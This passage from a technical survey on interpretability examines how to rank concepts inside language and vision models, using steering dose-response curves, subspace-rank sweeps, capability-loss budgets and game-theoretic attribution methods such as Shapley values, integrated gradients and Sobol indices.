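Suppose there are four words, and steering starts from a gloomy context and moves toward joy. At $\alpha = 1$, the model predicts exactly what it would after a joyful context.

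| $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "fine" | "sad" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" peaks just past $\alpha = 1$ and ends up lower than without steering. The probability of "fine", which doesn't belong to the target concept, peaks much earlier, as the theorem predicts for all such words. Scoring joy by the word "happy" alone would give an effect of +0.41 at $\alpha = 1$ and −0.12 at $\alpha = 3$.

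The total for the target concept behaves better. It always rises, along the sigmoid

$$p_\alpha(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha)}} ,$$

where $\lambda(\alpha)$ is the log odds of the target words against all others. If every target word had the same $M$ and every other word shared a lower one, $\lambda$ would be a straight line and the curve an ordinary logistic. Otherwise the dose axis is stretched in some places and squeezed in others, by amounts that depend on the context. For a different concept whose words have neither the highest nor the lowest $M$, the theorem's formula sends the probability to zero at both extremes, although the accompanying text describes a return to the unsteered value.

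Cross-entropy, the model's average loss on its training text, follows another pattern. For small $\alpha$,

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j(M) ,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ the variance of $M$ over the words that may follow it. There is no linear term, because the model already predicts its training text as well as possible and a step either way makes it worse. The initial slope is zero for every concept, so a gradient score based on this loss couldn't rank anything. The curvature could, but it measures general disturbance: in this model, the variance is the same quantity as the sensitivity $v^\top F v$ that determines how much steering disturbs the output.

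Real transformers normalize the activation before computing the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the dose grows, the logits then approach limits that depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. At very large doses, the height of the curve reflects which words the vector makes more likely, so a high plateau is weak evidence that the model relies on the concept when it reads ordinary text.

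Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. Single-word probabilities rose and fell as predicted, and cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero and leveled off at large doses. The predicted sigmoid for how often a concept appears in generated text fit less well. To estimate that curve, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. They describe the results as "mostly sigmoidal", with cleaner curves for joy than for lying. In one model, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had been counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of the early spike. A curve's shape can therefore depend partly on the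 scoring, which makes concepts harder to compare if the judge is more lenient about one than another.

### What measured curves look like

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured how far a one-dose comparison can mislead. It compared the effects of the same steering vector in ordinary chat and in a tool-using agent. These are two settings rather than two concepts, but comparing their curves poses the same problem. A common summary is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto scored, this ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11.

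A ratio near 1 could also hide opposite changes in the half-maximal dose. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had ratios of 1.00 and 1.04 at one dose each, which suggests steering worked about equally well in both settings. But Llama's half-maximal dose was 21% higher in the agent, while Qwen's was 37% lower. The Llama result is less secure, since its confidence interval includes zero when Pinto excludes the highest doses.

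A fitted curve can misplace the half-maximal dose. In one experiment on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response climbed almost to its maximum at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, where the text was incoherent. The fitted curve put the agent's half-maximal dose 20 units above the one for chat, while reading the halfway point directly from the data put it 3.6 units below. Pinto discarded the case, even though it was the largest positive shift in the study. In the remaining cases, the size of the shift varied by up to a factor of three depending on the formula used for the curve, but its sign was stable. Pinto's minimum for fitting a curve is five doses that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the half-maximal dose. Only one of 25 pairs of curves from an earlier study met this minimum.

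Dose spacing matters most where the curve is steep. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered GPT-2 from aggressive toward calm text at five strengths, measured as fractions of the activation's length. A classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 at a strength of 0.01 to 0.041 at 0.02. If Jeong had tested only the lower strength, the steering vector would have seemed nearly useless. The model always chose its most likely next word, so a change to one early word could redirect the whole text, and an average over many prompts would probably fall more gradually. A shallow average curve may therefore mean that individual prompts change abruptly at different doses, rather than that the concept affects each prompt gradually.

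Effects measured at high doses can also be misleading, because some outputs are no longer usable. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compared steering with prompts meant to induce an emotion. At the highest dose, only 72% of outputs for gratitude and 77% for lack of control could still be parsed, so the measured effects describe only those outputs. The lowest dose had a smaller effect than the prompt for gratitude but a larger one for lack of control, so the same nominal dose was not equally strong for both emotions.

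Sometimes a dose-response curve is straight enough to summarize by its slope. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models toward care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity and scored their answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concept, the score changed almost linearly with the dose, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90. If two curves are straight lines through zero, the ratio of their effects is the same at every dose, so ranking by slope is fair throughout the tested range. The linearity is partly due to selection, since Yu and colleagues used the dose-response curves to choose which layer to steer. It also can't continue at ever larger doses, because the questionnaire has a fixed scale. The slopes depend on the chosen directions as well as the concepts. Steering with ten sparse-autoencoder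 features per concept gave a steeper slope in 17 of 20 combinations.

### Rank as a dose

A researcher can also plot the effect against the number of directions changed. Suppose that removing one direction erases grammatical number and lowers accuracy by 10 points, while removing one, two, three and four directions for part of speech lowers it by 4, 7, 9 and 11 points. Grammatical number has the larger effect up to three directions, and part of speech does from four onward. Jiang compares tasks at 32 directions, which is one point on each such curve. Unlike a steering curve, the curve for grammatical number has a natural end. Once the first direction is removed, a linear probe can no longer detect grammatical number, and removing more directions only damages other information.

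Cho and colleagues estimated how many dimensions carry a model's representation of whether an answer is correct. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a $k$-dimensional subspace so that swapping the coordinates inside it between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. They repeated this for nine values of $k$ from 1 to 32, at one layer in each of five models.

| Model | Best $k$ | AUROC at best $k$ | AUROC at $k = 32$ |
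|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

They also steered and erased the concept, but argue that neither result shows how many dimensions it occupies. Steering adds a single direction, and it can succeed whether that direction is the whole mechanism or one of eight. Linear erasure of a two-class concept never needs more than one direction, so its success can't distinguish those cases either. The sweep is informative because it varies $k$. If the effect were spread over 20 dimensions, the score should keep improving well past $k = 5$.

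The exact peaks deserve less weight. A 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best three-dimensional one, and its other directions can be ones that hardly affect the output, so a perfectly trained sweep should level off instead of declining. The drops of 0.01 to 0.03 probably reflect the difficulty of training a larger subspace on limited data, which could also shift the peak. The smallest $k$ that scores within a stated margin of the best would be a more stable summary. How well a probe can read the concept is no substitute for this measure. When Cho and colleagues varied the number of dimensions available to a probe, the peak was at three for both GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, while the swaps peaked at five and one, respectively.

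### Comparing behaviors at equal capability loss

Another way to choose the dose is to set a limit on the loss of general ability and find the strongest steering that stays within it, as Raj does. Raj first picks the layer where steering changes the behavior most, then tries coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A coefficient qualifies if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is within the limit on each of MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Raj keeps the qualifying coefficient with the largest behavioral gain and tests it on new data without further adjustment.

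Four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions give 56 combinations for each budget. A combination survives if the behavior still changes as intended on the new data and all three benchmarks stay within the budget.

| Budget | Combinations with any steering allowed | Survived on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

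The behavioral gains were stable, averaging 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the new data. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behavior, but only nine stayed within the budget. Some of these failures may be due to sampling error. Suppose that, on 1,500 questions, steering corrects 4% of the model's answers and makes another 4% wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't change, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is still more than one point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that the strictest budget is sensitive to sample size.

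A budget alone doesn't produce a ranking that holds at every dose. Suppose that each unit of dose lowers capability by one point for both A and B from the earlier example. With a budget of 1 point, A has the larger effect, at 0.20 to B's 0.18. B has the larger effect with 3 points, at 0.39 to 0.30, and with 5 points, at 0.50 to 0.33. Using a budget replaces dose on the horizontal axis with lost capability, which people care about, but the curves still cross.

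The budget is also a ceiling, so losses can still differ between behaviors. The loss may be only 0.5 points for one behavior, because its effect has already peaked or the coefficient has reached 2, and the full three points for another. To compare behaviors at equal loss, a researcher would have to interpolate between coefficients until the measured losses matched. Differences in starting level also affect the comparison. Raj scores every behavior on a common scale, the probability of one of two answers, but a behavior that starts at 0.9 can't gain more than 0.1.

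The measured loss depends on which abilities the budget covers. At the 3-point budget, steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% on average and lowered accuracy on a set of 64 math problems by 10.2 points, though the accuracy drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. Neither test was part of the budget, so a behavior whose side effects fall mainly on math would be allowed a larger dose than one whose side effects fall on common sense.

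### When the curves allow a ranking

For curves of the form $Md/(K+d)$, one concept leads at every dose exactly when it has both the steeper initial slope and the higher maximum. If each concept has one of the two, the curves cross once, at

$$d^* = \frac{M_A K_B - M_B K_A}{M_B - M_A} .$$

Curves with other shapes can cross more than once, so comparing the measured curves across the whole range is safer than relying on two fitted numbers. The range should stop where outputs become incoherent or where a random direction has as much effect as the concept's direction. If the curves cross only beyond that point, the ranking is the same at every usable dose. Where the confidence intervals overlap, the concepts are tied.

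Even if one concept has the larger effect at every dose, that ranking holds only for the chosen unit of dose. Switching from vector length to output disturbance rescales each concept's doses by a different factor. If one new unit equals one old unit for A and three for B, the curves no longer cross and B has the larger effect at every dose.

When the curves cross within the usable range, a researcher can report the ranking on each side of the crossing, such as A ranking higher up to a dose of 1.4 and B ranking higher above it. A reader with a particular dose in mind can then use the ranking that applies to that dose.

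## Can attribution axioms settle how credit is shared among concepts of unequal size?

Dose-response curves compare concepts one at a time, but a model's output often depends on several concepts together. Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied the similar problem of dividing a group's earnings among members who contributed unequally. They write down axioms, which are rules a fair division should obey, then prove that only one division obeys them all. A similar proof for concepts could replace the choice between corrections for size, but the standard axioms take the list of concepts as given, and a concept's credit depends on how finely the researcher has divided up the others.

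### The Shapley value

Let $v(S)$ be a model's performance when only the concepts in the set $S$ are available. The Shapley value adds the concepts one at a time in a random order and gives each the change in $v$ that it causes, averaged over all orders. With $m$ concepts, the credit for concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

It is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

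- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the difference between having all the concepts and having none.
- **Symmetry:** two concepts get equal credit if they make the same difference to every set of other concepts.
- **Null player:** a concept that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if $v$ is the sum of two measures, each concept's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

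Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to concepts under the name ConceptSHAP. To value a set of concepts, they keep only the activation's scores on those concepts, train a small network to rebuild the activation from them, and pass the result through the rest of the model. The value is

$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy using only } S - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{chance}} .$$

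They call this completeness, but it measures whether the concepts are sufficient for the model's predictions, not how thoroughly an edit removes them.

Their XOR example shows why the order of removal matters. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Without all $m$ concepts, one can only guess the output, so removing any one loses the whole score. Removing each concept on its own therefore gives it a credit of 1, for a total of $m$, whereas the Shapley value gives each concept $1/m$.

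Yeh and colleagues also used ConceptSHAP to score four concepts that their method found in a classifier of film reviews. They compared this ranking with one from a test that resembles steering, in which they added five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every review. The two rankings differed.

| Concept (typical words) | ConceptSHAP | Prediction after adding phrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
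| 1 ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 | **−0.413** |
| 2 ("not", "too") | **0.306** | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 ("movies", "like") | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 ("excellent", "perfectly") | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

Concept 4 ranks last under ConceptSHAP but has the second-largest effect on the predictions. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 ranks first because it helps identify mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 misses. The two columns measure different things, so the axioms can't make them agree. The ConceptSHAP scores add up to 0.90, but the efficiency axiom requires them to add up to the value of the four concepts together, which is 0.97, so the scores presumably contain some estimation error.

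### Splitting a concept changes the credit of the others

Suppose concepts A and B are each sufficient for an output. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so measuring importance this way gives both zero credit. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the concepts can be added, and whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each gets 1/2 on average.

Now suppose a researcher describes B as two concepts, B₁ and B₂, each of which is also sufficient. A comes first in a third of the orders, so its credit falls to 1/3 and the two parts of B get 2/3 between them, even though the model hasn't changed. If B were split into $k$ sufficient parts, A would get $1/(k+1)$.

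Splitting B can also raise A's credit. If B₁ and B₂ produce the output only together, A gets the credit unless both come before it, which happens in a third of the orders. A therefore gets 2/3 of the credit, and B₁ and B₂ get 1/6 each.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured a 7.3-point drop when they erased coarse part-of-speech tags with mean projection. If the coarse tags are the only concept on the list, they get credit for the whole drop. Adding the fine tags, whose erasure also erases the coarse ones, halves that credit to about 3.7 points, because erasing the coarse tags after the fine ones causes no further drop.

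Yeh and colleagues also had to deal with near-duplicates. Their method found 70 concepts in a classifier of animal photographs, and they dropped one of any two whose directions had a dot product above 0.95, which left 53. This precaution is sensible, but the cutoff affects the scores because a pair just below it still counts as two concepts, and each reduces the other's credit.

### Grouping the parts: the Owen value

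The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives the researcher a way to mark which parts belong together. As *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains, the calculation has two steps. The groups first divide the total among themselves by the Shapley value, as if each were a single player. Each group then divides its share among its members. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) defines the game between groups as

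$$v^{\mathcal B}(R) = v\Big(\bigcup_{r \in R} B_r\Big) ,$$

where $R$ is a set of groups and $B_r$ contains the members of group $r$.

If A forms one group and B₁ and B₂ form another, the game between the groups is the same as the original game between A and B, so A again gets 1/2 and each part of B gets 1/4. This holds whether each part of B is sufficient on its own or both are needed together. Splitting part of speech into 45 tags instead of 12 would therefore not by itself change the credit of the other concepts.

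The researcher still has to choose the groups. If each part of B is sufficient and the researcher groups A with B₁, leaving B₂ alone, A gets only 1/4 of the credit. Some linguistic distinctions have no obvious group. The fine part-of-speech tags distinguish singular from plural nouns, so this distinction could go with part of speech or with grammatical number. The Owen value requires groups that don't overlap, so the researcher has to choose between the two.

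### Weighting the concepts

In 1987, Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet dropped the symmetry axiom. Their weighted Shapley value requires the analyst to give each concept a positive weight, which changes how often each order occurs. Each order is filled from last place to first, and each place goes to one of the remaining concepts with probability proportional to its weight.

It seems natural to give A a weight of 1 and each half of B a weight of 1/2. If the output requires all three, the last concept to arrive gets all the credit, so A gets 1/2, compared with 1/3 without weights. But if each concept is sufficient, the first to arrive gets the credit, and a heavier concept tends to arrive late. A's credit then falls from 1/3 to

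$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1/2}{1 + 1/2} = \frac{1}{6} .$$

In this case, each part of B would need about 1.78 times A's weight to bring A's share back to 1/2. The right weights therefore depend on whether the concepts substitute for each other or work together, which the researcher may not know in advance.

The researcher also has to choose the weights. They could be based on the number of classes, the entropy of the labels, the number of directions or the variance removed, but these measures of size gave conflicting rankings before. The weighted value ensures that the credits add up correctly whichever measure is used, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

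### Credit for amounts

The Shapley value treats a concept as present or absent. Aumann-Shapley attribution, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for sharing costs, handles concepts that come in amounts. Integrated gradients applies it to neural networks. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, it moves from one to the other in a straight line and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

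$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt .$$

When the formula is applied to concepts, $x_i$ is the activation's coordinate for concept $i$. The formula multiplies the amount of the concept by its average slope, whereas a gradient score such as TCAV uses only the slope at the starting point.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare integrated gradients with Baseline Shapley, which switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one step. They show that, for a smooth function, Baseline Shapley approaches integrated gradients as we split each feature's change into ever smaller steps and treat every step as a separate player.

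Both methods satisfy the four axioms above, but so do infinitely many others when features can vary in amount. Both also satisfy affine scale invariance, which requires that credit stay the same when units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This removes one problem with gradient scores, which is that they depend on the length of a concept's vector. Doubling the length doubles the slope but halves the activation's coordinate along the vector, so the product stays the same.

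One further axiom separates Baseline Shapley from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi adapt theorems that Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin proved for cost sharing in 1999. Apart from some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity (a version of additivity), null player, symmetry, scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Under demand monotonicity, raising the amount of a feature can't lower its credit if the output never falls as the feature increases. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the same list with proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. Under proportionality, each feature's credit must be proportional to its amount when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features.

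Suppose $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a baseline of zero and amounts of 5 and 1. The output is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley averages what each feature adds over the two orders in which they can be added. The first feature adds $5^3 = 125$ if it comes first and $6^3 - 1^3 = 215$ if it comes second, so it gets 170, and the second feature gets 46.

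This also means that some ways of splitting a feature don't change its total credit under integrated gradients. If we replace the first feature with five features of amount 1 that enter the same sum, each gets 36, so the total is still 180. Under Baseline Shapley, the same split raises the total from 170 to 180.

Integrated gradients does not solve the splitting problem when each concept is sufficient on its own. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of A and B, from 0 to 1, and let the output be $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$, which reaches 1 when either is at full strength. A's credit is $\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = 1/2$. If we split B into two parts that are each sufficient, with strengths $b_1$ and $b_2$, the output is $1 - (1-a)(1-b_1)(1-b_2)$, and A's credit falls to $\int_0^1 (1-t)^2\,dt = 1/3$, as it does under the Shapley value.

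### What each axiom assumes about size

| Axiom | What it assumes about size |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Nothing |
| Null player | Nothing |
| Additivity | Nothing |
| Symmetry | Each concept on the list counts as one, however many classes or directions it has |
| Affine scale invariance | The unit of measurement should not affect credit |
| Demand monotonicity | A larger amount should not reduce credit if the output never falls as the amount rises |
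| Proportionality | Credit should grow in proportion to the amount, if the output depends only on the sum |

Symmetry is less neutral than it seems, because it makes A's credit depend on whether B is counted as one concept or two. The rule gives equal credit only to concepts that are interchangeable in their effects. When B is split into B₁ and B₂, each part gets the same credit as A, so A's share falls to 1/3.

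Proportionality makes a stronger assumption and, unlike most corrections for size, gives more credit to larger edits. If two concepts affect the output through the same sum and one edit is ten times as large as the other, the larger one gets ten times the credit. That is reasonable for measuring how much of a particular output came from each concept. It is wrong for determining which concept has the stronger effect per unit, because the difference in credit comes entirely from the difference in size.

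### Sobol indices

Sobol indices share out the variation in the output instead of its level. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used them to rank concepts in image classifiers. CRAFT cuts images into crops, collects their activations, and approximates each one as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few learned directions, which serve as the concepts. It then multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records the output $Y$. If $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random multipliers except concept $i$'s, the total Sobol index is

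$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

The numerator is the variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were fixed. It includes the concept's interactions with other concepts, so the indices can add up to more than 1. To score a group of concepts, we replace $M_{\sim i}$ with the multipliers of all concepts outside the group.

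Scoring the parts of a split concept as a group doesn't undo the effect of the split. Suppose A and B each add up to 2 points to the output, independently of each other, so each has an index of 1/2. If we describe B as two parts that each add up to 1 point, A's index rises to 2/3 and the index of B's parts as a group falls to 1/3. This happens because the parts have separate random multipliers, which are often high for one part and low for the other, so B's total varies less. If B were split into 44 equal parts, A's index would be 98%. The group's index returns to 1/2 only if its parts share one multiplier.

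When A and B are each sufficient, splitting B lowers A's index instead. The table shows this for the output $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$ from the previous example, before and after splitting B into two sufficient parts.

| Method | A, with B whole | B, whole | A, with B split | B, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
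| Owen value, parts of B grouped | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted Shapley, parts at half weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

CRAFT also shows how much freedom researchers have in choosing the parts. When a concept is hard to interpret, the method takes the 10% of crops that express it most strongly and factors their activations again at an earlier layer, splitting the concept into sub-concepts. When people were asked whether a concept or one of its sub-concepts better fit an image crop, they chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. Researchers who want readable concepts therefore have a reason to keep splitting them, even though this may change a ranking.

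To test the ranking, the *CRAFT* study removed concepts in order of importance and tracked the output on more than 100,000 images. The output fell faster when the order came from Sobol indices than when it came from TCAV. This is good evidence that the Sobol ranking is better at finding concepts whose complete removal matters. TCAV measures slopes, so it is at a disadvantage in a test that removes each concept entirely.

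### When the model is linear

The difference between slopes and amounts is clearest at the last layer, where a class score is a weighted sum of activations. If concept $i$ is present in amount $u_i$ and raises the score by $g_i$ per unit, the score is

$$y = \beta + \sum_i u_i g_i ,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) worked out what common importance scores reduce to in this case:

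| Score | Value in the linear case |
|---|---|
| Gradient (used in TCAV), SmoothGrad | $g_i$ |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, removing one at a time | Proportional to $u_i g_i$ |
| RISE (average output under random masks that keep concept $i$) | A constant plus a multiple of $u_i g_i$ |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient under noise) | 0 for every concept |

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, removing concepts one at a time, and RISE are all provably optimal on three standard tests. Two of the tests remove or add concepts in order of importance. The third checks whether the scores of a random set predict the effect of removing it.

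The Shapley value with a baseline of zero is also $u_i g_i$ here, so most of these methods agree when there are no interactions. Sobol indices are proportional to $(u_i g_i)^2$, so they give the same ranking by absolute size but can't distinguish a concept that raises the score from one that lowers it.

All three tests set $u_i$ to zero, which removes the whole amount, so this result doesn't settle whether amounts should count. Suppose A is present in amount 3 with a slope of 1, and B in amount 0.5 with a slope of 4. Removing A lowers the score by 3 and removing B lowers it by 2, so A should rank first. If the test removed only 0.1 units of each, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.4, and ranking by slope would be optimal. The theorem identifies the best attribution scores for complete removal, but a researcher still has to decide whether complete removal is a fair comparison.

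### Contributions that add up

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built image classifiers in which the concepts' contributions at any layer add up exactly to the class score. The network expresses its activations as a sparse combination of learned concepts. The later layers work like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input, so each concept's contribution is its amount times its weight. In one image, the color yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

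Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance on eight images from each of 50 classes. Both the class score and overall accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by gradient or by Sobol index, especially at earlier layers. Part of this lead was to be expected, because gradients leave out how much of each concept is present, and Sobol indices take many model runs to estimate when there are 8,192 or more concepts. CRAFT uses 32 sampling designs for its few concepts per class, while Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had the compute for only four, which still took more than 32,000 model runs per image. The results therefore don't show how FaCT's contributions compare with a well-estimated Sobol index, or with gradient times input.

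The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the total, as efficiency requires, but deleting a concept doesn't necessarily lower the score by its contribution. The weights depend on which concepts are present, so deleting one can change the contributions of the rest.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also warn that importance measures have to be compared on the same set of concepts at the same layer. Sets differ in how many concepts they contain and in how evenly importance is spread among them. If one set concentrates most of the score in five concepts and another spreads it over 500, deleting five concepts will do more damage in the first, even if both rankings are perfect. The same problem arises when comparing concept rankings across studies, since a concept's share depends on what else is in the set.

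At early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. When they protected them from deletion, the sharp initial drop disappeared, though FaCT's contributions still did better than the other two measures. A concept that is equally active in every image gets large credit if the baseline is zero and none if the baseline is its average, so its rank depends on which baseline is used to represent its removal.

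### Defining removal

Every method that divides a total among features needs a baseline, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows with a short proof. If a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature has any effect, so each should get zero credit, and the credits can't sum to 5. They can only sum to the output's difference from a baseline. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) notes that choosing a baseline means deciding what value a missing feature would take, and that neither zero nor the average is always a good choice.

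Another option is to fill in missing features with their expected values given the features that remain. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs $y^2$ and never uses $x$. In the data, $(x, y)$ is $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$ equally often and, very rarely, $(5, 5)$. The output is 25 on the rare example and about 2.5 on average. Because $y$ is always 5 when $x$ is 5, knowing either feature is enough to determine the output, so each gets half of the 22.5-point difference. Baseline Shapley gives $x$ no credit. Both methods satisfy the null-player axiom, but with expected values the axiom only denies credit to features that carry no information about the output, whether or not the model uses them.

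ConceptSHAP has a similar problem, because it trains a new network to rebuild activations from the available concepts. Take the earlier example of a model that uses only the number of the subject, $A$, while the number of a nearby noun, $B$, agrees with it in 90% of sentences. If the model is always right and chance is 50%, then $\eta(\{A\}) = 1$ and $\eta(\{B\}) = (0.9 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8$. Having both also gives 1. The Shapley credits are

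$$s_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.2) = 0.6 , \qquad s_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0) = 0.4 .$$

The nearby noun gets 40% of the credit for an output it doesn't affect.

Using erasures to define $v$ would be closer to a causal test, but it requires erasing every combination of concepts, which is 63 erasures for the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied. INLP would reduce accuracy to its minimum in many of them. LEACE would remove at most 104 directions for all six properties together, so the experiment is feasible. It would still mix the credits of correlated concepts.

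### Impossibility results

Correlation causes a further problem when researchers generalize beyond one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that depend on different features. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same across both models is therefore unfaithful to one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied and so is incomplete. This is less of a problem when studying one trained network, because the ranking doesn't have to hold across training runs. It matters for claims such as "language models rely more on part of speech than on dependency labels",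 especially when the evidence comes from a single model.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the axioms can limit what credits reveal. Its theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods. If there is only one concept, efficiency requires its credit to equal the output at its current dose minus the output at the baseline. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the current dose, while another's rises from 0 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.5 at the same dose. The credit is 0.5 in both cases, although a slightly higher dose would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

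The theorem extends this to many features. For any credit and any behavior near the current input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. A test based on the credit therefore can't reliably distinguish a model whose output rises with the feature from one whose output falls. The test's worst-case chances of being right about each kind of model add up to at most 1, which a coin flip achieves. The result requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range of interest. It doesn't apply to linear models, so it is consistent with the optimality results for the last layer.

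Worst cases could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, they proved that the credit and the slope disagree in sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method beat chance by much on images.

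These experiments used input features such as pixels, not concepts. The theorem should carry over to concepts at a hidden layer if the layers after it are flexible enough. The theorem concerns changes near the current input, so it doesn't show that credits misstate the total difference from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that bear directly on it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is more sensitive to a small change in sentiment or in formality can make both changes and compare the outputs, without dividing credit between them.

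## Is there one true answer to which concept matters more?

Making two changes and comparing the outputs still requires deciding when a change in sentiment is as large as a change in formality. Statisticians, biologists and philosophers had the same trouble with other pairs of causes, such as genes and environment, long before anyone edited a network's activations. The difficulty already appears in a case as simple as

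$$y = 2a + 0.5b ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ vary independently, $a$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 and $b$ with a standard deviation of 1. Raising $a$ by one unit adds 2 to $y$, while raising $b$ by one unit adds 0.5, so $a$ matters more per unit. Raising each by one standard deviation adds 0.2 and 0.5, so $b$ matters more per standard deviation. More data wouldn't settle the matter, because the equation and both spreads are already known exactly.

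### The case against standardized coefficients

Social scientists often compare causes by their standardized coefficients. If $\beta$ is a cause's ordinary coefficient, $s_x$ its standard deviation and $s_y$ that of the outcome, the standardized coefficient is

$$\beta^s = \beta\,\frac{s_x}{s_y} .$$

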